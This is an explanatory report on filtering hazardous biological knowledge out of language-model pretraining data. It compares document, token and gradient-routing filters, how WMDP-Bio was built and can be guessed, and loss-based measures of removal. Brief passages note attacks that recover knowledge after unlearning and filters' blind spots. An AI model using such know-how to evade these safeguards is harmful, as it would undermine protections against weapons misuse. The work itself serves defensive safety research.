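
The Strong Filter did better on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio by 2.3 points, and the Weak Filter did better on multiple choice by 1.4 points. Neither difference is convincing, because the limited number of questions alone gives a standard error of roughly 1.6 points for a score of about 35% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, and about 1.3 points on the cloze version. The baseline scored 8 to 12 points higher than both filtered models, a gap far too large to be explained by this error.

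The two filters also differ less than their names suggest, because their models trained on the same filtered text for the first 500 billion of 550 billion tokens. Any difference between the models has to come from the last 9% of training.

In Appendix B, O'Brien and colleagues fill in the missing combinations by also using the two-stage filter in pretraining. EleutherAI adds an "extra weak" version with a classifier threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.0105.

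| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, cloze (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (Strong Filter) | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Blocklist | Two-stage (Weak Filter) | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 |
| Extra weak | Extra weak | 38.02 | 29.37 | 44.13 |

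The researchers conclude that using the blocklist alone removes the most proxy knowledge but slightly reduces general performance, and that the best choice depends on which of the two a developer values more. The averages support this, but the differences in proxy knowledge are too small to rank the filters on a leaderboard. Averaged across the two versions of WMDP-Bio, the four combinations of the blocklist and the two-stage filter all score between 29.9% and 31.0%, compared with 39.7% for the baseline.

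EleutherAI also reports scores for three of the models before annealing. These scores are the closest match to DataComp-LM's filtering track, because at that stage the models had been trained only on DataComp-LM text.

| Pretraining filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, cloze (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.25 | 36.06 | 42.80 |
| Blocklist | 33.29 | 25.65 | 43.46 |
| Two-stage | 33.53 | 24.72 | 41.04 |

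The two filters again removed about the same amount of proxy knowledge. The blocklist deletes everything the two-stage filter deletes and more, so it should harm general knowledge at least as much. Yet its model scored 2.4 points higher on MMLU than the two-stage model, and also beat the unfiltered one. After annealing with the same filters, the order reversed. These differences most likely come from chance variation between training runs. If chance can move MMLU scores by 2 points, it could also explain the 1.7-point drop that the Strong Filter appears to cause.

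Only repeat pretraining runs could settle this, and the researchers describe just one run for each filter, though they repeated their attacks on the finished models at least three times. Cost is the obvious reason, since the pretraining runs came under a $476,000 computing contract. The version that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same table of filter combinations and adds no repeat runs.

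Annealing raised the baseline's cloze score by only 0.3 points, so web text alone had taught the model nearly all the proxy knowledge that the cloze questions could detect. Organisers of a future contest who used cloze questions could probably skip annealing and stay closer to DataComp-LM's own recipe, although they might still need as many as 500 billion tokens.

The extra weak filter is the most informative comparison because it differs most from the others. It removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed, and 2.02% of the annealing documents. It still achieved about three-fifths of the Strong Filter's reduction on the cloze version and about two-thirds on multiple choice. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from a small set of documents that the classifier flags with fairly high confidence. Achieving the rest requires deleting much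 more text, though this barely changes scores on the general tests. A developer who wants to keep as much biology as possible might reasonably prefer the extra weak filter, even though it removes the least hazardous knowledge.

All of these filters are settings of a single design, and they share an advantage that other filters might not have. O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist and trained the classifier on the WMDP-Bio proxy papers, which include papers that the test's question writers had used as sources. The filters therefore target the kind of text the answers came from, even though they weren't built from the questions themselves. A filter built from a different definition of dangerous biology might keep just as much hazardous knowledge out of a model and still get a worse score on WMDP-Bio.

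## What have other controlled filtering experiments found?

Other research groups have removed different subjects from different corpora, with the same main result. A model trained without a subject becomes worse at it and loses little ability in other subjects. The groups agree less on what makes a good filter. In one experiment, adding the most accurate classifier made the filter useless. In others, researchers got better results by filtering parts of documents, or by keeping the unwanted text and changing how the model learned from it.

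### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

All the *Deep Ignorance* filters were versions of one design. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues compared several designs for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, prompted with a written description of what to flag;
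- a comparison of two models, which flags a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does;
- fastText, the cheap method that did best among DataComp-LM's quality filters;
- a search for names on a list of especially sensitive items.

The researchers had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents to answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones to answer questions from WMDP, the larger test that includes WMDP-Bio. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). The fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94.

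Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step, and adding the list of names as an extra way to flag documents.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples, whereas *Deep Ignorance* had made up for deleted documents by repeating a little of the remaining text.

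The two-step filter failed, as its model scored slightly higher on WMDP than the unfiltered model, even though the second step used the classifier with the best F1 score. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were too different from real training text. The classifier test should have been favourable, because the harmful documents came from the same set of questions that the models later had to answer. The experiment doesn't prove that the prompted classifier was bad at filtering, because it never filtered the corpus alone, but choosing a filter by F1 score would have led to a poor choice here.

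The list of names brought no consistent benefit, so the researchers kept the fine-tuned classifier alone. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. The drop is only 2.9 points, but someone who guesses gets 25%, so the unfiltered model was just 8.7 points better than guessing. The filtered model was 5.8 points better:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

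The filtered model therefore lost about 33% of the advantage over guessing, the reduction that Anthropic reports. Comparing centered accuracies gives the same figure.

The 33% figure is not very precise because the starting advantage was small. If the two margins are independent standard errors, the reduction is uncertain by 5 to 6 percentage points. The 33% figure also comes from one of several thresholds, and it will look somewhat too good if the researchers picked that threshold after seeing the results. A contest could prevent this by requiring entrants to fix their thresholds before the final test.

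The filter caused no significant drop on the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU and, separately, MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, though the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues had found that chemistry and biology scores fall first when a filter is too aggressive, so they used those subjects to choose between filters.

Outside researchers can't test another filter in this comparison, because Anthropic used its own pretraining data and describes the model only as medium-sized. Rathi and Radford's experiment is much easier to repeat.

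### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on FineWeb, the broader collection that FineWeb-Edu comes from. O'Brien and colleagues added scientific papers because they had a similar problem. A hazard-filter contest that used ordinary web text and small models would probably have the same problem.

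Medicine was the forget domain, and biology was the adjacent knowledge that the models should keep. Virology, immunology and human physiology counted as medicine, while psychiatry, epidemiology and public health did not. Rathi and Radford based this definition mostly on the topics in their medical tests, so their filters, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, had the advantage of targeting the topics that the tests covered.

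Their main idea was to filter individual tokens, because medical knowledge is scattered across pages on other subjects. About 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical by their own labels. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the pages it keeps.

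Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model neither reads the token nor learns to predict it.

Single tokens are hard to label because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The researchers took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they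 used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages.

To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They measured each model's loss on medical and biological articles. At any given medical loss, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology, so token filtering preserved more adjacent knowledge while removing the same amount of medical knowledge. This is much better evidence than a comparison at one threshold, where a filter can seem more precise just because it removes less.

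The largest models were also tested after further training on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions. Those trained on filtered data scored near chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on the other subjects in MMLU.

The filters differed more on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers about 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times according to a figure caption. Document filtering reduced correctness less. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but included *Salmonella* and other unrelated causes. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying and social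 media as causes.

Document filtering had another drawback, which appeared only after the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as it refused health questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. DataComp-LM would not detect a side effect like this because it tests only base models.

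### Does a better classifier make a better filter?

Unlike Anthropic, Rathi and Radford found that more accurate classifiers generally produced better filters. They filtered the corpus with several token classifiers of different quality, setting each threshold so that the classifier marked exactly 20% of tokens, and then trained models on the filtered data.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested their classifiers on different kinds of text. Rathi and Radford used real documents, including pages from the corpus they were going to filter, whereas Chen and colleagues used documents written by a language model. If so, a contest could use classifier accuracy to screen out weak entries with little compute, as long as the test documents came from the contest's own pool. The contest would still have to train models to produce the final ranking.

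Rathi and Radford also measured how much labelling errors matter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels. The first few errors did the most harm, and each further error added less. Lowering the threshold made up for some of the damage, because even an inaccurate classifier catches most of the medical tokens if it removes a lot of text. But it also made the models worse at everything else.

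When the researchers left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering was about ten times less effective by their measure. A contest should therefore apply each entrant's filter from the start of training.

### Training methods that tolerate missing labels

When a filter's classifier misses a document, the model trains on it like any other. Some newer methods keep the unwanted text in the corpus and try to confine what the model learns from it to a part of the model that the developer can delete.

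*Beyond Data Filtering* introduces one of these methods, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of the network for the forget domain, and treats text in three ways:

- When the text has a "forget" label, training changes only the reserved part.
- When the text has a "retain" label, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- When the label is missing or uncertain, training proceeds normally and can change the whole network.

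After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero. This should also remove much of what the model learned from unlabelled documents. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in a subject, new text on that subject mostly changes the same part, even without a label. The researchers call this absorption, and they confirmed it by measuring how strongly training on unlabelled text affected each part of the network.

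Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to forget. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide a chosen share of the labels. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter, while ordinary filtering was already noticeably worse. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained normally on 144 million Spanish tokens but kept only as much Spanish as a standard model would learn from about 965,000.

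In exchange, the SGTM model was slightly worse at English. In the 1% test, its final English loss was about the same as the loss the ordinary filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training. Losing the benefit of about a fifth of the training would be expensive for the developer of a large model.

The second test is closer to real filtering. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's automatic classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. SGTM removed more biology than either filter. It did better than the strict filter on the related sciences, but worse than the weak one. It also slowed general learning by 5% or 6% (the paper reports both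 figures).

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and in the main experiment it also trained the shared core about half the time. Switching off a module removes the model's knowledge of that subject. A developer can therefore get several models with different knowledge from one training run, whereas filtering requires a new run for each.

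The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up 0.25% of the training text, which is far less than biology's 3.7% share in the Wikipedia test and probably more realistic for hazardous material. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering removed similar amounts of the targeted knowledge and kept similar amounts of everything else. GRAM's advantage was that it needed a fifth of the computing power used to train the five filtered models.

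GRAM removed much more knowledge of sensitive subjects than filtering did when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues tested this with 400-million-parameter models and treated all unlabelled text as harmless when filtering. They report each result as a compute ratio, the share of its training compute that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same loss. A lower ratio means more removal. On the sensitive subjects, the ratio was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers had to change the sizes of the modules and the core to get good results, so GRAM may need retuning when the labels are poor.

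These results are promising, but the labels in the Spanish and GRAM tests were missing regardless of what the documents contained, whereas real classifiers make systematic mistakes. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier, for example, learned only from English text and might miss hazardous papers in other languages. Absorption might not work nearly as well if none of the labelled examples resemble the missed documents. The Wikipedia test is more convincing because its errors came from a real classifier, but it covers one broad subject and a small model. Both research groups measured knowledge only by how well the models predict text, so neither established whether a model could still answer questions about a dangerous subject.

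### What belongs in a data-filtering contest?

Document filters fit the rules of DataComp-LM's filtering track without changes. Anthropic's filter, both *Deep Ignorance* filters and Rathi and Radford's document filter could have been entered.

Token filtering doesn't fit the benchmark, because the organisers' training script would need a record of which tokens to skip. The rules seem to allow an entrant to cut the medical words out of each page and submit the rest. But Rathi and Radford did not test plain deletion, and training on broken sentences might make the model worse at language in general.

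It would be better for the organisers to change the script for everyone, so that each dataset could include a mask marking the tokens to skip. They would then have to decide how to count the training budget, because a model still uses computing power to read masked tokens even though it doesn't learn to predict them. If two models read the same number of tokens but 20% are masked for one, that model is trained to predict a fifth fewer tokens. A document filter avoids this loss by replacing deleted pages with others from the pool.

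SGTM and GRAM change the model or how its weights update, both of which a fixed recipe is supposed to hold constant. If they competed with ordinary filters, nobody could tell whether a winning entry had a better classifier or a better training method.

Methods that change how a model is trained need a separate track, in which the organisers would supply the text and labels and entrants would supply the training method. Every entrant should get the same total computing power, because these methods can use extra computation that a token budget doesn't measure. GRAM, for instance, uses extra parameters whenever it trains a module, and Roland and colleagues shortened its training to compensate. *DETER*, which regularly interrupts pretraining to push the model away from the removed documents, would also belong in this track. Its comparison of how much the models retain doesn't yet account for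 the computing power that those interruptions use.

The organisers should provide a complete set of labels, a set with random gaps, and a set with the mistakes of a real classifier. They should also enter a plain document filter that uses the same labels, because the advantage of SGTM and GRAM seems to depend on how bad the labels are. Without that filter for comparison, a method could win mainly because the organisers chose an error rate that suited it.

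A perfect filter would be another useful reference wherever the true labels are known. Roland and colleagues ran such a filter on children's stories sorted by topic. On topics the filtered models had never seen, the average compute ratio was still 0.78, and GRAM's was 0.77. The stories share so much vocabulary and structure that a model can predict an unfamiliar topic quite well. Even perfect filtering can't bring the ratio close to zero on text like this, so that would be an unreachable target for a contest.

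*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies this idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks ("experts"). The router sends text on the hazardous subject to certain experts, which the developer removes after fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and before releasing it. Authorised users can still use the full version. The training track would therefore need a rule about whether entrants may control fine-tuning. Its organisers should also run every test on the version that the public would receive.

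### The beginnings of a shared protocol

Rathi and Radford's set-up is becoming a standard for experiments on medical knowledge. *DETER* uses the same corpus and forget domain, and many of the same tests. It measures medical knowledge on PubMed, adjacent knowledge on the biology archive bioRxiv, and general knowledge on arXiv and the philosophy collection PhilPapers, all of which Rathi and Radford used. It also includes their token filter as a baseline.

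This overlap already allows a rough check on an earlier result. With models of about one billion parameters, *DETER* reports how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Document filtering raised it by 1.27 for medicine and 0.44 for biology, while token filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With both filters, the increase for medicine was about three times the increase for biology, so token filtering looks stronger here but no more precise. Rathi and Radford's sweep is better evidence on precision because it compares the filters over a range of thresholds, while *DETER* uses one setting for each. Still, the two results don't obviously agree, and a contest would be a good way to find out why.

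The studies still differ in most of the other ways that matter for a ranking:

| Study | Corpus | Forget domain | Largest model | Measure of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's pretraining data | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium" | Multiple-choice accuracy |
| Rathi and Radford | FineWeb-Edu | Medicine | 1.8B | Loss on articles, multiple-choice accuracy, judged answers |
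| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Wikipedia; bilingual stories | Biology; Spanish | 254M | Loss on held-out text |
| Roland and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, code and arXiv papers; children's stories | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp; story topics | 5B | Compute ratio |
| *DETER* | FineWeb-Edu | Medicine | 1.0B | Loss on articles and on correct answers |

Even *DETER* and Rathi and Radford's paper are not directly comparable. *DETER* removes the most medical documents until it has removed 20% of the corpus's tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the best F1 score. *DETER* also uses Muon as its optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. Rathi and Radford tried Muon but dropped it because it left their larger models undertrained. They report accuracy on medical exams, while *DETER* reports the loss on the correct answers because accuracy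 can stay near chance in small models.

The studies also vary in how well they account for chance. *DETER* pretrains each model only once. *Beyond Data Filtering* averages its Wikipedia results over three runs, and Roland and colleagues do the same for models below two billion parameters.

DataComp-LM could settle several of these differences fairly easily, because its recipe already fixes the optimizer and the evaluation code. Its standard training length of about 20 tokens per parameter is also what Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and *DETER* use. Choosing the forget domain is harder, because medicine is the only one that two of these groups share, and it is just a proxy for the knowledge that a hazard filter is meant to remove.

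## How can the removal of hazardous knowledge be measured?

An evaluator can check the documents that a hazard filter removed, or test a model trained on the documents it kept. Checking documents takes much less computing power and is a good way to find harmless text that the filter deleted. But only testing a trained model can show whether the hazardous knowledge is gone, and each way of testing misses something, so a fair comparison of filters needs several measures.

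### Scoring a filter without training a model

Suppose a pool has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A filter flags 900 of the hazardous ones and, by mistake, 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Three scores describe the result:

- Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous: 900 / 10,890, or about 8%.
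- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in the formula 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is about 0.15.

On a test set with 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter would flag 900 hazardous documents and 10 harmless ones. Its recall would still be 90%, but its precision would be 99% and its F1 score 0.94. The filter is no better or worse than before, and only the share of hazardous documents has changed. Plain accuracy is even less useful, because a filter that flagged nothing would correctly classify 99.9% of the pool.

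The same effect appears in real data. O'Brien and colleagues measured a precision of 44% for their blocklist on a test set that included web pages, and 58% on one without them.

A filter with low precision may still do little damage. The filter in the example deletes only 1% of the harmless text, but that 1% could come from all over the web or include most of the pool's immunology. Precision is 8% in both cases, so an evaluator also needs to know which subjects the deleted harmless text covers.

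### What audits of real filters have found

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, audited SafeLM, a classifier that rates how harmful a document is from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They ran it on text from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, and had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents that SafeLM rated severe, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. The mistakes included website registration records, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets.

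This is largely because severe documents are rare. SafeLM gave its top rating to about 1% of documents, so those that Claude confirmed correspond to only about 3 in every 10,000 documents in the corpus. Minder and colleagues also chose to flag too much rather than too little, because they used SafeLM mainly to decide where to add short ethical comments, and a comment on a harmless page does little damage. A developer who used the same threshold for deletion would lose 5.5% of the corpus's tokens, most of them probably harmless.

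The audit does not measure recall, because Claude checked only documents that SafeLM had rated 3 or higher. To estimate recall, someone would have to search the documents that the filter let through. If one in 10,000 of those is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one hazardous document. A language model could check that many documents, but the estimate would depend on the model's judgment, as the SafeLM audit does.

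*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared seven filters on the same samples of Common Crawl. Five of them used word lists or toxicity classifiers to flag harmful language, and they often flagged different text. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that a fastText classifier flagged.

The other two were quality filters, and they were poor substitutes for harm filters. The one that favoured text similar to Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences, but more than 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. If every entrant in a hazard-filter contest uses the same quality filter, organisers should not expect it to help remove hazardous text. It may even raise the share of hazardous text, because much of that text is well-written science.

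Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, which they call a benchmark, is about toxic language and involves no model training, so it cannot show what a model would learn. Its most useful idea for hazard filters is to compare removal rates across groups. All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. An audit of a hazard filter could similarly count removed documents by scientific field to check whether the filter removes an especially large share of vaccine research or epidemiology.

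Labels for toxic text don't reliably identify hazardous knowledge. For example, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) classifies harmful web pages as "topical" or "toxic" according to their intent. Intent has little bearing on whether a page is hazardous, because a model can learn as much from a well-meaning research paper as from a malicious post.

### Why accurate labels are not enough

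An accurate classifier can still make a weak filter. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score on web pages than their token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), but document filtering slowed the learning of medicine only about 30-fold, compared with 7,000-fold for token removal. The F1 scores are not strictly comparable because one is calculated over documents and the other over tokens, so the document score ignores medical passages on otherwise non-medical pages.

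Text can also teach a subject that it does not seem to be about. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from scraps of French in a few of them. Someone labelling those pages by language would correctly have called them English.

Recall also doesn't show which documents a filter misses. Suppose two filters each have a recall of 90%. One misses a random tenth of the hazardous documents, while the other misses everything about one pathogen and little else. The second filter leaves that pathogen's literature intact, so the model can learn it thoroughly. With the first, what the model learns depends on how often the remaining documents repeat what the deleted ones contained.

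### How experts built WMDP-Bio

Most experiments on biological hazards test the trained model with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which uses the test for a different purpose, reports that the released version of the full benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 in WMDP-Bio.

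*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes how its makers tried to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. They began with a threat model, a list of the steps an attacker must take, from choosing a biological agent to building and testing it. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about knowledge that comes before, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous steps. The questions had to go beyond general biology, which a model should keep, but stop short of anything an attacker could use directly.

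At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more experts looked for sensitive information, and the team dropped any question that raised concerns. The whole set cost more than $200,000 to develop. WMDP-Bio covers six topics, including the history of bioweapons, techniques for reconstructing viruses, and research that makes pathogens more transmissible.

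The makers think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. This makes the scores useful for comparing hazard filters, since a successful filter should lower them. However, a weak model also gets a low score, so a filtered model's score is meaningful only in comparison with an unfiltered model's.

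Developers still use the test. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models, whereas the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored 53% on the same full set.

One advantage of WMDP-Bio for a contest based on DataComp-LM is that no entrant's model could have memorised the questions from the pool. The pool contains only pages collected before 2023, and the questions came out in March 2024.

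### Guessing the right answer

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knows no biology can get 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer. Both of their main filtered models scored lower than this on the full test.

To find the guessable questions, the researchers gave three large language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, leaving the robust subset of 868.

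| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered (%) | Strong Filter (%) | Weak Filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

Surprisingly, filtering lowered scores most on the guessable questions. If the clues were only length or style, the filtered models should have used them about as well as the unfiltered one. Many of these questions can probably be guessed only by a model that knows enough biology to tell which option is a true statement. If so, the robust subset leaves out some questions that measure knowledge and may understate how much the filters removed.

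The subset also retains some clues. The reported scores imply that the three models averaged about 30% on its questions without seeing them, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of questions also changes whether the Strong or Weak Filter ranks higher, although the gaps are again small enough to be due to chance.

Guessing can also look like the recovery of lost knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP after an attack on a model that had undergone unlearning. The longest option was correct for 52% of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, and for 14% of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery was better guesswork.

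The cloze version avoids the problem by not showing the options. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, and removed them, which left 1,076. The cloze version is much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, scores 26 points lower on it than on the full multiple-choice test. A model might have learned a fact and still give a low probability to the test's exact wording of it, so a cloze score near chance is weaker evidence that the knowledge is missing than it seems.

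*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice tests and found that earlier repairs had fixed the intended flaw but added others. Badly written questions tended to lower scores and could change how models ranked. Every question in HellaSwag, one of the four tests that *Deep Ignorance* used to check general ability, broke several of the audit's writing rules. Organisers should therefore audit the tests of retained knowledge as carefully as the tests of removed knowledge.

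### Measuring loss instead of accuracy

Accuracy records only whether the model preferred the right answer. Loss records how much probability the model gave to the right text, so it can detect a change that is too small to alter any answers. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token | the tokens before it).

Successful removal shows up as a higher loss on text from the forget domain.

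The test text needs careful preparation because averaging the loss over all words dilutes the effect of removing a subject. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a few example sentences and found that the removal raised the loss on the subject's technical terms but hardly changed it on ordinary words. Rathi and Radford had a language model discard articles outside the subject, then removed unrelated tokens from the rest.

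*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* adds two precautions. The researchers dropped test sequences nearly identical to training sequences, which a model could have memorised, and made a separate test set for each level of filtering. A text benchmark could similarly use separate sets for, say, dangerous virology, ordinary virology and immunology to show how far a filter's effect extends.

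However, measuring loss on ordinary text can bias the comparison towards one kind of filter. Loss masking does not train the model to predict medical tokens, which is the ability this test measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem, so they also tested their largest models with questions.

A compromise is to measure loss on the correct answers to test questions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) expresses this in bits per byte:

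bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

Suppose the correct answer is 20 bytes long. The unfiltered model gives it a probability of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits, which is 0.5 bits per byte. The filtered model gives it one in a million, or 1.0 bits per byte. Both models might get the question wrong because they give a wrong option a higher probability, but bits per byte shows a large difference between them.

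This is especially useful for small models, whose accuracy is often near chance. On 90% of the benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*, small-model experiments better predicted which choice would win at a larger scale when they used bits per byte instead of the usual score. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) describes bits per byte as an established way to choose pretraining data, but cites a warning that it is unfair for comparing models that split text into tokens differently. A fixed recipe avoids this problem because every entrant uses the same tokenizer.

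Even so, a higher loss on correct answers does not prove that the model has lost the facts. A filter that deletes research papers might lead the model to assign lower probability to all technical language, including the wrong answers. Organisers should therefore calculate bits per byte for the wrong options too. If the loss rises equally on all four options, the model has probably become less familiar with the vocabulary. If it rises more on the correct option, the model has lost some of its ability to distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones.

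### Turning loss into a compute ratio

A loss of 3.5 instead of 3.2 is hard to interpret, because some subjects take much more training than others to improve by the same amount. Roland and colleagues solve this with the compute ratio. Let *L*(*s*) be the unfiltered model's loss on a subject after *s* training steps, and let *L*⁻¹(ℓ) be the number of steps it needed to reach a loss of ℓ. If the filtered model finishes with a loss of ℓ_f and the unfiltered one with ℓ₀, then

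compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(ℓ_f) / *L*⁻¹(ℓ₀).

A ratio of 1 means filtering made no difference. To find *L*, the researchers measure the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α), where *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants.

For example, suppose *A* = 10, α = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0, and training lasts 100,000 steps. The unfiltered model finishes with a loss of 10 × 100,000^(−0.1), or about 3.16. If the filtered model finishes at 3.5, the unfiltered one reached that loss after (10 / 3.5)^(1/0.1), or about 36,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.36. On another subject, where *A* = 6 and α = 0.05, the same loss gap of 0.34 would give a ratio of about 0.15, which means the filter removed much more.

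Other studies report this ratio in different forms. A "compute slowdown" is its reciprocal, and a "compute penalty" is 1 minus the ratio.

| Result | As reported | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal, medicine (Rathi and Radford) | 7,000-fold slowdown | 0.00014 |
| Document filter, medicine (Rathi and Radford) | 30-fold slowdown | 0.03 |
| Both document filters, biology (*Beyond Data Filtering*) | 95% and 96% penalties | 0.05 and 0.04 |
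| Weak filter, related sciences (*Beyond Data Filtering*) | 7% penalty | 0.93 |
| Strict filter, related sciences (*Beyond Data Filtering*) | 67% penalty | 0.33 |

The last three rows show why the measure is useful. The weak and strict filters removed almost the same amount of biology knowledge, but the strict one also removed most of what the model would have learned about medicine, chemistry and the environment. Both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge (ratios of 1.10 and 1.15) because they had trained on more general text in place of the deleted articles.

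The conversion does not make the studies fully comparable. Roland and colleagues compare the filtered model with earlier stages of one unfiltered training run, whereas Rathi and Radford compare it with unfiltered models of different sizes. A small model that has finished training usually reaches a given loss with less compute than a large model stopped early, so Rathi and Radford's method will probably show a larger effect from filtering.

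The 7,000-fold figure also seems to require extrapolation. If training compute grows with the square of model size, the largest unfiltered model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. The result still means that token removal worked very well, but the exact number deserves little weight. A contest should use one method for every entry and treat ratios close to zero as approximate.

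### What these measures miss

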